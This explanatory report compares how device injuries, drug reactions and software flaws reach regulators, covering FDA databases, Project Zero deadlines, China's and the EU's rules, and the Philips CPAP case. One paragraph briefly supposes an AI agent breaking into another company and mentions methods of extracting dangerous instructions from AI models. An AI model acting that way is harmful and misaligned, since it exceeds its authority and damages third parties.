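Health care professionals' knowledge and attitudes seem to matter a good deal to whether they report adverse drug reactions. An earlier review linked both strongly to under-reporting. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) set out to update that review. The link fits the trials in which training doctors raised the number of reports several-fold.

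However, manufacturers can sometimes account for most of the loss. Between 2002 and 2013, about 32,000 women told the manufacturer of Essure, a permanent birth control implant, about adverse events. Over the same period the FDA received 1,023 reports, according to MedTech Dive's account of Lalani and colleagues' paper, so only about 3% of the complaints seem to have reached the regulator. Some complaints may have been too mild to require a report, and the two counts may not use the same unit. Even so, the women had already reported their problems, but to a company with a reason not to pass them on. Lalani and colleagues recommend that patients, doctors and hospitals report directly to the FDA, whether or not they also tell the manufacturer.

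### AI-enabled devices

The FDA had authorised 950 medical devices with AI functions by August 2024, and manufacturers report incidents involving them under the same rules that apply to pumps and staplers. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 of these devices to just 943 reports in MAUDE between 2010 and 2023.

Two products accounted for 63% of the reports. One identifies microbes in patients' samples, and most reports about it concerned misidentifications. The other measures blood glucose through a phone app. Babic and colleagues also state that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of reports, but this is hard to reconcile with their breakdown, in which the top four product types account for 82%. They caution that the companies with the most reports may be the most diligent. Products with few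 reports can also have serious failures. A remote heart-rate monitoring system had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

The categories were unreliable, as Lalani and colleagues' findings would suggest, but here the known errors exaggerated the harm. Manufacturers filed two of the 943 reports as deaths, both of people who used the glucose monitor. In one case the family said the death was unrelated to the device, and in the other nothing suggested a link.

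Babic and colleagues also object to a report filed as an injury, in which a heart test wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The company traced the mistake to an analyst rather than to the software. This objection is less convincing because FDA rules count user error among the factors that can make an event reportable. A regulator would surely also want to know that patients were receiving false results from a product that depends on both software and people.

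Reports about AI-enabled devices were also less complete. The event date was missing from 32% of them, compared with 22% for devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. No report included the location of the event. These gaps matter because an AI system that works well in one hospital may fail in another with different patients. Manufacturers sometimes tried to fill the gaps but couldn't. In one case, the user of a glucose monitor refused to help the company's staff work out what had gone wrong.

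Many AI faults are invisible in any single case, and better forms would not solve this deeper problem. Suppose a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 have it. The device is badly wrong, since about 80 should have had the disease. But no individual doctor has seen it fail, because any patient who turns out to be healthy could have been among the expected 20%. The fault appears only when someone compares many predictions with the patients' outcomes.

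Letting doctors report directly to the FDA would not reveal such a fault, because they have nothing to report. A manufacturer that collects results from many hospitals may be able to see it. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers tell the FDA every quarter about important changes in a device's training data or conditions of use, and check whether the device treats similar patients alike. The FDA would still depend on the manufacturer's account, but it would no longer have to wait for someone to recognise an incident.

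Software without AI also appears in few reports. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that only 215 of the 5.1 million reports from 2015 to 2019 were filed under product codes for stand-alone software. Lakhan (2025), in *Postmarket Safety Surveillance of FDA-Cleared Prescription Digital Therapeutics*, searched for reports on 13 prescription apps that treat conditions such as insomnia and depression, and found two. One came from a woman with a seizure disorder who had seizures after using an insomnia app. The app's label said people with seizure disorders should not use it. The other was a complaint that an app for attention deficit disorder did not work.

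Lakhan, who works for a company that makes two of the apps, says that having only two reports may be a sign of safety but warns against relying on it. Some of the apps had few users, and patients who become more anxious or give up on an app may not think to report it. The count could be low because the apps are very safe or because the reporting system hardly reaches their users.

### A new database for the same reports

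In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single platform to replace its separate databases. The platform immediately took over FAERS and the display of vaccine reports, and the FDA planned to add MAUDE in May. In early May, Boldrick and Fitzgerald (2026) still expected MAUDE to move by the end of that month.

The new system changes who can see reports, and how quickly, much more than it changes what the FDA learns. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the launch did not change the requirements for submitting reports. Hospitals still send injury reports to the manufacturer first.

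The public display can also mislead readers about routes by suggesting that almost everyone reports directly. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring System* counted 32.8 million drug reports on the platform in March 2026 and found that it attributed 49% to health professionals and 48% to consumers. Manufacturers sent about 96% of the reports that Moore and colleagues studied, so the label presumably describes the person who first reported the problem, not the company that wrote the report.

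FDA staffing may matter more than database software, because publishing reports sooner does little for patients if fewer people have time to follow them up. In February 2025 the government laid off about 180 employees of the FDA's device centre, according to AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025). It later reinstated some of them. Everhart thought the cuts would probably fall hardest on staff who monitor devices already in use, because manufacturers' fees pay for many of those who review new ones.

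### Rates, causes and publicity

These databases lack the data on use needed to calculate a failure rate, and even a researcher who obtains sales figures may get the wrong answer. A recent comparison looked at two kinds of implanted defibrillator, one that sits under the skin and one with a wire that runs through a vein into the heart. Both can give a patient a shock that isn't needed. MAUDE reports of such shocks amounted to 3.5% of devices distributed for the first kind and 0.2% for the second, according to *When signals diverge, what MAUDE can and cannot tell us*. But a clinical trial and large registries, which follow patients whether or not anyone files a report, had found similar rates for both.

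On those figures, one device looked more than 17 times as bad as another in MAUDE, though the two were about equally prone to the fault. The likely reason is that doctors report problems they don't know how to handle but deal with familiar ones without reporting them. A regulator comparing a new product with an old one should expect the same distortion, whether the reports come directly from doctors or through manufacturers.

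An adverse-event report does not establish what caused the event. *Thermal products dominate FDA adverse-event reports for electrophysical agents* examined MAUDE records filed as deaths and found that they included messages from consumers and allegations about house fires. More than one record may also describe the same event. Such reports can help the FDA decide what to investigate, but nobody has independently checked their claims about the cause.

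Publicity can change the number of reports without any change in the product. The Essure implant is a clear example. The FDA had received 1,023 reports of adverse events over more than a decade, but *Safety reporting of Essure medical device* (Zou, Davis and colleagues, 2023) found 4,994 in MAUDE from the first ten months of 2018 alone. By then, lawsuits and years of news coverage had given women reason to connect old symptoms with the implant and had given the manufacturer reason to pass on complaints. The new platform may strengthen this effect, since Reed Smith, in *FDA AEMS*, expects plaintiffs' experts to use it. Lawsuits can expose incidents that a manufacturer had kept to itself, but they also encourage doubtful claims, and regulators cannot tell from a rising count how many of each it contains.

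## Software flaws: vendor first or government first

Manufacturers of medical devices hear of most injuries before the FDA does, mainly because they can investigate them. In software, telling the maker first also helps protect users, because anyone who learns of a vulnerability (a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit) before the vendor fixes it can use it to break into other people's computers. Security researchers therefore usually tell the vendor privately and publish after a fix or a deadline, a practice they call coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

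Reporting software flaws to the vendor first has needed no regulator for most of its history. Since 2021, China and the EU have passed rules that involve governments before a flaw is fixed.

### From finder to public record

The finder may be a hobbyist, a university researcher or a company's security team, and may want money, prestige or just entertainment. The finder sends the vendor a technical description of the flaw. The vendor reproduces it, judges how serious it is, then writes and releases a patch. If many vendors share the flaw, or one of them doesn't answer, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which fits this report's definition of a neutral intermediary. Finally, one of several hundred authorised organisations gives the flaw a number in a public catalogue, so that everyone can refer to it the same way.

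*Dragon tails*, a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, explains that the rules for disclosing software flaws vary a great deal (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022). HackerOne, a platform that connects finders of flaws with vendors, sets a final deadline of 180 days in its public programmes, while Google allows 90. In April 2022 only four of the EU's 27 members had a national policy on disclosure.

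Google's rules are the best documented. Its Project Zero team looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. Under the team's policy (Google Project Zero, 2019; last updated July 2025), a vendor has 90 days to release a fix. If it does, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. A vendor that promises a fix within 14 days after the deadline can get an extension. The table shows how these rules would apply to a flaw reported on 2 March 2026.

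| What the vendor does | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| Releases a fix on 11 April | 11 May |
| Gets an extension and releases a fix on 10 June | 30 June |
| Releases no fix and gets no extension | 31 May |
| Replies that it will not fix the flaw | On receiving the reply |
| Releases no fix for a flaw that attackers are already using | 9 March |

The fourth row has no equivalent in the American device rules. A pump manufacturer that reasonably concludes its pump did not cause an injury can keep its reasoning on file and report nothing, whereas if a software vendor dismisses a flaw, Project Zero immediately publishes the details along with its own assessment of the vendor's answer. The team believes this has made vendors assess its reports more carefully, and says it rarely disagrees with them about how severe a flaw is. That is one team's impression, and few other finders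 have Google's leverage.

### Whether deadlines speed up patches

Vendors have reason to patch more slowly than their users would like. Suppose that each day without a patch costs users $10,000 in expected damage, of which the vendor bears $1,000 through complaints and lost sales. If finishing a day sooner would cost the vendor $3,000 in overtime, it won't do so, even though its users would gain far more. A publication date gives the vendor more reason to hurry, because if it misses the date, it has to explain to customers why attackers can read about a flaw it hasn't fixed.

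A deadline can also be too short. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models the choice as one between a public-spirited planner and a vendor, and treats the protected period as affecting both the speed and the quality of the patch. Project Zero recalls several patches that were incomplete or introduced a new flaw.

For more than a decade, Google's researchers reported flaws without setting deadlines for vendors. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Google's Project Zero does set deadlines, and by July 2025 it had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws before users could get a patch. Since it began offering extensions in February 2015, vendors have fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. Project Zero published the other 60 unfixed.

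Of the 298 flaws that missed the 90-day deadline, vendors fixed four-fifths within the next two weeks. This suggests that vendors plan their work around the deadline. But Project Zero grants extensions only to vendors that promise a fix within those two weeks, and some of them had probably finished the work and were waiting for their monthly release date.

None of this is a controlled comparison, because vendors' security teams also grew more professional over the same years and Project Zero has no matching set of flaws that it reported without a deadline. Its more specific evidence, that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and another doubled how often it released security updates, has the same weakness. Some of the gain may also have come from vendors delaying fixes for flaws that others reported, since Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors fix the flaws it reports ahead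 of those that arrive without a deadline. If every finder set a deadline, vendors would have to hire more people or miss some of the dates.

One objection to publishing an unfixed flaw is that it helps attackers. Project Zero replies that it usually publishes only one of the several flaws an attacker would need, that anyone who can build the rest could probably have managed without its help, and that a patch normally follows soon after a missed deadline. It also argues that secrecy protects users less than vendors assume, because attackers regularly find the same flaws independently. Project Zero knows the field well, but it is also defending its own policy.

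### Announcing that a report exists

In July 2025 Project Zero began telling the public about flaws much earlier, within about a week of reporting them to the vendor. It now names the vendor and the product and gives the date of the report and the deadline, but does not describe the flaw. Willis (2025), who announced the change for Project Zero, explains that a fix often has to pass through several companies. For instance, a chip maker may fix its driver before the phone makers that use it have added the fix to their own updates. With early notice, the phone makers know to ask the chip maker about a fix.

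Willis concedes that the notices may bring unwelcome attention to vendors whose products no other company builds on. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) expressed mixed feelings about the change. Google called it a trial, and Project Zero's tracking page, *Reporting Transparency 2025*, shows that it continued into 2026.

Project Zero's public notices prove that a vendor was told about a flaw, so its silence no longer suggests that it didn't know. A copy of a hospital's injury report would give the FDA the same evidence about a device manufacturer. Project Zero maintains that the notices give attackers nothing useful.

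Google applies the same policy to Big Sleep, an AI system that looks for flaws. Automated searching could make the deadline less effective. Suppose that a few volunteers maintain a free program and can fix ten flaws in 90 days. If AI tools report 30, then 20 will pass the deadline unfixed, and publishing them would expose users without speeding up the fixes. Many vendors would face a milder version of this problem, but the *CSRB Log4J Key Findings and Recommendations Summary*, from the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that studied a serious flaw found in 2021, describes the open-source community as thinly resourced and led by volunteers. Finders who use such tools may have to send patches with their reports, as Project Zero often does, or space the reports out.

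### China's 48-hour rule

In July 2021, three Chinese government bodies issued regulations on software flaws, which took effect that September. According to *Sleight of hand*, another Atlantic Council report (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), companies doing business in China must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering it. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. They also may not exaggerate a flaw's severity or release code that demonstrates an attack.

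China's rules allow a company to report a software flaw to the vendor before the government. The law firm Garrigues explains that a supplier that finds a flaw in somebody else's component must notify its maker immediately and the ministry within two days. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), said the regulations explicitly support giving information directly to vendors, including foreign ones. But vendors rarely finish a patch in two days, so the government will normally learn of a flaw while attackers can still use it.

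The best-known case concerns Log4j, a free component that programs use to record their activity. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, privately emailed the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, about a severe flaw. An attacker could exploit it with as little as a chat message in the game Minecraft, and by one estimate a tenth of all digital systems were vulnerable. By 9 December Chen had written again to warn that people were discussing the flaw on security forums.

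The ministry learned of it on the same day, according to a Bloomberg report cited in IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2022). That was 15 days after the discovery and 13 days after a 48-hour deadline would have passed. The ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about threats. Scott and colleagues could not establish whether the ministry relied on the new regulations or on a clause in the partnership contract. They consider Alibaba's conduct close to best practice, since Chen told the people who could fix the flaw and kept them informed.

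Alibaba Cloud said in its defence that it had followed industry practice and had not at first realised how severe the flaw was (Caixin Global, *Alibaba Concedes It Was Slow to Report Software Bug*, 2021). The second point is relevant to any reporting rule. If a company reports urgently only the flaws it recognises as serious, the regulator's notice of the worst ones depends on someone's first impression. A rule that covers every flaw removes the need for that judgement, but sends the ministry many trivial reports.

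If Alibaba had met the deadline, the ministry would have had nearly two weeks' warning before the flaw became widely known. It could have used that time to help Chinese companies prepare, or to let government hackers exploit the flaw. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the regulations made such exploitation possible.

Cary and Del Rosso traced the reports from the ministry, which must share them with the police ministry and China's national computer emergency team. Organisations with access to that team's own database include a company that has worked for the military and a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. In 2017, the security company Recorded Future had already found statistical evidence that the intelligence service delayed publishing serious flaws in a separate database while its hackers used them.

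Intelligence officers can therefore access the reports, and there is good reason to suspect that they use them, but the evidence of actual use under the 2021 rule is weaker. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using a growing number of previously unknown flaws and called the rule a likely cause, but it had less than a year of data. The rule may also help defenders. If Chinese security companies can read all the reports, they can learn to detect an attack before a patch exists, but Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that the companies have this access.

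A regulator that hears early may also fail to tell the vendor. From 2018 to 2020, the national team's database published a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. In 2022 it published ten. The team may have been waiting for patches, as the new rule requires. But Cary and Del Rosso argue that if the ministry had been telling vendors, they would have issued patches and the flaws would have appeared after a delay. At least one foreign company told them that it was reporting its own flaws to the ministry but received no reports of flaws that others had found in its products, and that it was hearing much less from Chinese researchers than before.

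That account comes from a single unnamed company, and broader data suggest a smaller effect. Scott and colleagues examined public credits for discovering flaws across several vendors and open-source projects. They found that the regulations affected the supply of research in some circumstances, but less strongly and consistently than they had expected. Their report came out only a year after the rule took effect, too soon to capture a slow decline.

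### The EU's 24-hour rule

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software on the EU market, from baby monitors to smartphone apps. Most of them apply from December 2027. The reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026 as planned, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026).

A manufacturer must report any flaw in its product that it knows attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines:

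| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Full notification | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | One month |

The manufacturer files through a single online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Under Article 14, reproduced in Prighter's *Reporting obligations of manufacturers*, the report goes simultaneously to ENISA and to a national response team, normally the one in the country where the manufacturer has its main base. That team alerts its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. In exceptional cases it may hold the alert back on security grounds, which the European Commission defined in more detail in December 2025. Once a remedy exists and the manufacturer agrees,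 ENISA adds the flaw to a public European database.

Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform was working by mid-September. There appear to be no public figures yet on how many reports manufacturers have filed since then, or how promptly.

Reporting still starts with the manufacturer, even though governments hear before the public does. A researcher who sees an attack has no duty to tell anyone, and the 24-hour reporting deadline starts running only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the attack. A manufacturer that doesn't look for attacks on its products may have nothing to report, and ENISA will find it hard to distinguish that manufacturer from one whose products nobody has attacked.

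The incentives to report are nevertheless stronger than in many maker-first systems. A draft from member state governments set fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover for failing to report, according to The Record's *EU governments reject requiring manufacturers to report vulnerabilities to central cyber agency*. Under the act's text, as published by Springlex, notifying does not in itself increase a company's liability. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the chance of discovery matters as much as the fine, and for software that chance is probably high. Victims and security companies can see the same attack, and outside researchers can find the same flaw, whereas few people can examine a pump that failed in one patient's home.

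### The objection to early government access

In October 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the act, 56 security experts asked them to drop or rewrite the 24-hour duty. The signatories came from organisations including Google, Panasonic and Trend Micro, according to the digital rights group EFF. Their letter, published by R Street as *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), argued that the duty would give dozens of government agencies a running list of unfixed flaws.

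Such a list would be a target for hackers, who have broken into well-protected government stores of flaws before. The agencies would also be tempted to use the flaws for spying, which the draft did not forbid. And researchers might stop reporting flaws to vendors if each report set off many government notices. The experts wanted a ban on offensive use and an exemption for flaws exploited only in good-faith research. They also wanted manufacturers to report a flaw only after a fix or other remedy was public, and within 72 hours of that point.

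Even a small risk of a leak from each recipient adds up. If 27 national teams each hold the same report and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁷, or about 24%. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with anyone but the vendor because, in its experience, wider sharing under a promise of secrecy has led to more leaks and slower patches.

Governments also had doubts about the original proposal, which sent every report straight to ENISA. Bart Groothuis, a member of the European Parliament who worked on cybersecurity, warned that this would make the agency a target for hostile states and criminals. In 2023 the member states proposed sending reports to national teams instead. Those teams could delay sharing them, and ENISA would run only the platform between the teams. Hans de Vries, a senior ENISA official, said in The Record's *EU cyber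 agency will not create active vulnerability database* that the agency intended to pass on notices quickly and not to build a huge store that someone could hack.

This answers part of the objection. The power to delay can keep knowledge of an especially dangerous flaw within one national team, but the final act restored ENISA as a simultaneous recipient, and any platform that carries reports is worth attacking, whether or not it is called a database. Some national teams, including Italy's, belong to their country's intelligence service. The legislators made no concession on timing, so manufacturers must still send the first warning within 24 hours, usually before a fix exists.

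The better defence of the EU rule is that it covers only flaws that attackers are already using. At least some criminals know of such a flaw whether or not governments are told, and an early warning may help other potential victims. China's rule covers every flaw, including those known only to an honest finder, so it gives the government much more that it could misuse. Even so, wider knowledge of an exploited flaw can do harm. De Vries recalled Dutch cases in which a fix took up to a year, and feared that announcing a few attacks would encourage more.

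The two sides also disagree about how much a warning reveals when it says only that a flaw exists. In their letter, the experts claimed that a skilled person could reconstruct a flaw just from knowing that it existed. Less than two years later, Project Zero began publicly announcing the existence of unfixed flaws and denied that this would help attackers. A notice that names only a product is vaguer than a report that attackers are exploiting it in a certain way, which suggests that an early warning should contain only the technical detail the recipient needs.

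Whether a government needs the warning depends on what it can do with it. Cary and Del Rosso oppose copying China's rule in the United States because the government has neither the authority nor the means to defend private networks. They cite data from 2018 and 2019 in which vendors patched a reported flaw in nine days on average, which would leave officials little time to act. The EU's national teams can at least warn organisations in their own countries, but nobody has yet measured whether those warnings prevent attacks.

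### Where incidents differ from flaws

A finder can keep a software flaw secret until the vendor fixes it, but an incident has already affected someone. When a pump injures a patient, no attacker could use the news to injure the next one, and the FDA would use it only to prevent more injuries. The strongest argument for keeping governments out of the early stages of software disclosure therefore does not justify telling a device manufacturer 30 days before its regulator.

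An exploited software flaw is also an incident, and the EU's procedure for reporting one would suit many other products. The manufacturer sends a warning within a day, adds facts within three days, and explains the cause when it knows more. American device manufacturers can usually wait 30 days before sending anything, partly because their first report is supposed to include an investigation. Separating the warning from the explanation would let regulators learn of a problem early without making manufacturers guess at its cause.

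Publication deadlines are harder to transfer to other fields. They work in software because the finder understands the flaw, can demonstrate it to anyone who has the program, and is free to publish. If a vendor called the flaw harmless, someone could soon prove otherwise. A nurse who saw a pump stop can't make it stop again on request, and the manufacturer may be the only party that has opened it. Publishing the nurse's account after 90 days would pressure the manufacturer to respond but would not establish what went wrong.

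Some products, such as AI systems, raise the problems of both flaws and incidents. A method of getting dangerous instructions out of an AI model is a flaw that its finder can keep quiet. If an AI agent breaks into another company, that is an incident with a victim. A report of the break-in may also describe a method that others could copy. This is a good reason to restrict who reads the technical details, but not to delay telling the regulator about the break-in.

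## Four cases from medicine and driverless cars

A manufacturer rarely has a security reason to keep an incident from its regulator, yet regulators often learn of incidents late or not at all. Databases seldom show why, but official investigations sometimes do, because investigators read a company's emails, question its staff and establish when each step happened.

The four cases below concern a surgical tool, a reusable medical scope, a breathing machine and a driverless car. Reporting failed at a different point in each. Surgeons didn't recognise an injury as reportable, hospitals didn't report infections, and a manufacturer kept complaints in its files for years. The car company briefed officials within a day of a crash but never mentioned the worst part.

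### Power morcellators: an injury that nobody thought to report

A power morcellator is a spinning blade inside a tube. It cuts tissue into pieces that a surgeon can remove through a small incision. Surgeons used it to remove uterine fibroids, which are noncancerous growths, or the whole uterus. But a few women who seem to have fibroids actually have a uterine sarcoma, an aggressive cancer that is hard to tell from a fibroid before surgery. Cutting up a sarcoma can spread the cancer through the abdomen and make the patient much less likely to survive.

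The FDA had known since it cleared the first morcellator in 1991 that the device could scatter tissue, according to GAO's *Cancer Risk Led FDA to Warn Against Certain Uses of Power Morcellators* (2017). The labels of 12 of the 25 models it cleared recommended using a bag when cutting up tissue known or suspected to be cancerous, but this advice didn't help women whose cancer nobody suspected.

Some doctors had already published warnings. GAO found 30 articles from 1980 to 2012 that mentioned the risk of spreading tissue or the need to remove every fragment. One from 2010 described a patient whose surgeons discovered a sarcoma only after the operation. In 2012, a review of 1,091 morcellations at one hospital reported a rate of unsuspected sarcoma nine times the 1 in 10,000 usually quoted to patients. That rate amounts to about one case, which was weak evidence by itself, but the review was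 published a year before the FDA received its first report.

The FDA first heard of a case in November 2013, more than 18 years after it had cleared a morcellator for gynaecological surgery. In December the Wall Street Journal wrote about the case, and the FDA received the first formal reports. The agency then moved fairly fast, and by April 2014 it had reviewed the literature, estimated that 1 in 350 women having surgery for fibroids had an unsuspected sarcoma, and discouraged doctors from using morcellators on fibroids. In July one manufacturer, Ethicon, withdrew its morcellators worldwide. A professional society disputed the FDA's estimate, saying the true risk was more like 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 2,000.

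A surgeon who did 50 of these operations a year would encounter a hidden sarcoma about once in seven years on the FDA's estimate, and once in 30 to 40 years on the society's. At either rate, few surgeons could have noticed a pattern, which helps to explain the lack of reports.

Officials from two hospitals and a doctors' group told GAO that, before November 2014, physicians who did see a hidden cancer spread would probably not have considered it reportable, because the morcellator had cut and removed tissue as intended. Those physicians had probably misread the rule, which covers any serious injury a device may have contributed to, whether or not it malfunctioned. In November 2014 the FDA stated explicitly that these cases were reportable.

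By September 2016 the FDA had identified 285 reports of cancer spread by morcellators. Manufacturers had sent more than 88% of them, and patients, families and physicians about 10%. Hospitals and other facilities had sent less than 2%, or at most five reports. Manufacturers could report only what somebody had told them, and FDA officials noted that news coverage and lawsuits can prompt people to tell a manufacturer about old events. Only five of the 285 reports concerned events after the November 2014 warning, though surgeons had largely stopped using the device by then.

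In a 2017 interview with The Cancer Letter, Marcia Crosse, the director of GAO's health care team, pointed out that large medical centres have staff whose job is to make these reports. She hoped the case would be a "wake up call".

Sending hospitals' reports to someone else would have achieved almost nothing here, since hospitals wrote hardly any. A channel for patients looks more useful. Patients, families and physicians had no duty to report but sent at least five times as many reports as hospitals did, although they did so after newspapers had described what to look for.

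A regulator could have found this pattern sooner by comparing surgical records with later cancer diagnoses, which doesn't require anyone to recognise an incident. A registry of fibroid treatments, which the FDA advises, began enrolling women in December 2015 and planned to include about 10,000. If all of them had surgery, the FDA's estimate implies that about 29 would have a hidden sarcoma.

### Duodenoscopes: infections that hospitals did not pass on

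A duodenoscope is a flexible tube that doctors pass down a patient's throat into the top of the small intestine. Hospitals clean and reuse it, and bacteria that survive the cleaning can infect the next patient.

*Preventable Tragedies*, a January 2016 report by Democratic staff of the Senate health committee, linked closed-channel duodenoscopes to at least 25 incidents of antibiotic-resistant infection between 2012 and spring 2015, which sickened at least 250 patients worldwide. That April, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *FDA Document Suggests Higher Number of Duodenoscope Incidents Than Previously Reported* (2016) cited an FDA document indicating that the Senate staff's count was too low.

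These infections were easier to recognise than a hidden sarcoma. A single infected patient could have caught the bacterium anywhere in the hospital, but the incidents averaged ten patients each. Once several people had the same resistant bacterium after the same procedure, staff had good reason to suspect the scope.

In December 2015 the FDA began inspecting 17 hospitals after learning of infections there from duodenoscopes or cancer spread by morcellators. It chose five because of morcellators and presumably most of the others because of duodenoscopes. According to GAO, the director of the agency's device centre said the events seemed to be ones that hospitals had to report, but the FDA had not seen matching reports in its database.

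The FDA could not tell from an empty database who had failed to report. Injury reports go through the manufacturer, so either the hospital had not reported or the manufacturer had not passed the report on. The agency had to send inspectors to find out. If hospitals had been required to send the FDA copies of their injury reports, the agency could have checked its own files instead.

The inspectors found that some hospitals had not sent required reports of deaths or serious injuries. Some had no adequate procedure for reporting, and staff often didn't know the rules or had no training in them. The FDA receives few reports for the number of hospitals in the country, so it concluded that these hospitals were not unusual.

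Hospitals may have stayed silent partly because they risked little by doing so. The FDA can enforce their reporting duties but has mostly focused its resources on manufacturers. In the 2015 fiscal year, its inspectors reviewed incident reporting in 875 of their 2,185 device inspections and found problems in 284 of those. After inspecting the 17 hospitals, the agency met with some of them about what to correct and later ran a public workshop.

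Requiring hospitals to send the FDA a copy of their reports would therefore have exposed a manufacturer that held a report back. But a hospital that didn't know it had to report to the manufacturer would not have written to the FDA either.

### Philips breathing machines: complaints kept for years

People with sleep apnoea repeatedly stop breathing at night. A CPAP machine keeps their airway open by blowing air through a mask. Philips Respironics, an American subsidiary of the Dutch company Philips, put polyester-based polyurethane foam in its CPAP machines and ventilators to make them quieter. In heat and humidity the foam can shed particles and release gases, which the user may then inhale.

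The FDA inspected the company's plant near Pittsburgh after the 2021 recall. Most of the dates below come from the inspector's observations (FDA, 2021), which are not the agency's final findings. The first entry and the identification of Japan come from a joint investigation by ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2010 | Philips finds foam particles in a machine that a customer returned |
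| October 2015 | Philips asks its foam supplier about foam breaking down |
| November 2015 | Another Philips company tells technicians in Japan to replace the part containing the foam in ventilators |
| April 2016 | A test of foam from returned ventilators finds it brittle and chemically damaged |
| August 2016 | The supplier confirms that the foam is likely to break down |
| April 2018 | Philips opens a preliminary inquiry into its ventilators |
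| June 2018 | It closes the inquiry and starts replacing ventilator foam during maintenance, without telling the FDA |
| August 2018 | An internal email records a decision to keep using the same foam in ventilators |
| June 2019 | Philips opens a formal investigation that also covers CPAP machines |
| January 2021 | A risk assessment finds that degraded foam poses a significant biological risk |
| April 2021 | Philips tells the FDA that it intends to act |
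| June 2021 | Philips announces the recall |

Almost 11 years passed between the first entry and the company's notice to the FDA. Philips maintains that it understood how serious the problem might be only in early 2021. That is hard to accept in full, since the inspector listed 14 tests and assessments, dated from April 2016 to January 2021, that had raised concerns about the foam or its emissions. But the most alarming ones, on possible cancer risks, date from July 2020 onwards.

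Between 2011 and April 2021, Philips sent the FDA 30 reports that it linked to the foam, and none described an injury or death, according to the FDA's *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* (2024). How many it should have sent is disputed:

| Who counted | Complaints about foam | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Philips, confirmed cases | 1,254 | 2014 to April 2021 |
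| ProPublica and the Post-Gazette, complaints withheld from the FDA | More than 3,700 | 11 years before the recall |
| FDA inspector, keyword search | More than 222,000 possible cases | 2008 to 2021 |

The head of Royal Philips, the parent company, objected to the largest figure, according to Citeline's *‘A Very Broad Search’*. The objection is fair, because the inspector's keywords included "black", "debris" and "airway", which would turn up many complaints unrelated to foam. But Philips's own count was too low, because it left out seven of the 17 ventilator complaints that the company had recorded as foam problems in 2018. On the two narrower counts, the FDA received a report for roughly 1% to 2% of the complaints, close to the 3% for the Essure implant.

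Philips told the reporters that it had evaluated complaints case by case and decided that they did not need to be reported. It later submitted them "out of an abundance of caution". The FDA replied that many should have been submitted at the time. The rule on malfunctions leaves room for such disagreement, because a single machine with black dust may just need cleaning. By the end of 2014, though, the company had more than 500 such reports.

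Only Philips could see that pattern. Some users washed black particles out of their tubes or found them on their pillows, but each user could observe only one machine. The reason to tell the manufacturer first is that it sees reports from many users and can examine returned machines. Philips had both advantages, but for years it neither warned its users nor told the FDA what its tests had found.

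The company's 2018 evaluation of the danger from its ventilators also shows how an interested party can understate a risk without inventing anything. The company rated harm as unlikely, partly because a patient's airways would trap particles and the patient would cough them up. The inspector pointed out that this describes healthy lungs. Ventilator patients cannot breathe well enough alone, and some breathe through an opening in the neck. The company also assumed that a humidifier and a bacterial filter would protect patients, although the ventilators work without either. The evaluation did not cover CPAP machines, which contained the same foam and had prompted about 80 confirmed complaints from 2014 to 2017.

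The FDA had received reports, from Philips or someone else, on at least 14 of the 17 ventilator complaints in that evaluation. But when Philips searched MAUDE for them in early 2021, it found only three. If a manufacturer looking for reports about its own foam missed at least 11 of them, FDA staff who had no reason to search for foam would have struggled to notice the problem. Another ProPublica investigation examined the FDA's failure to protect users.

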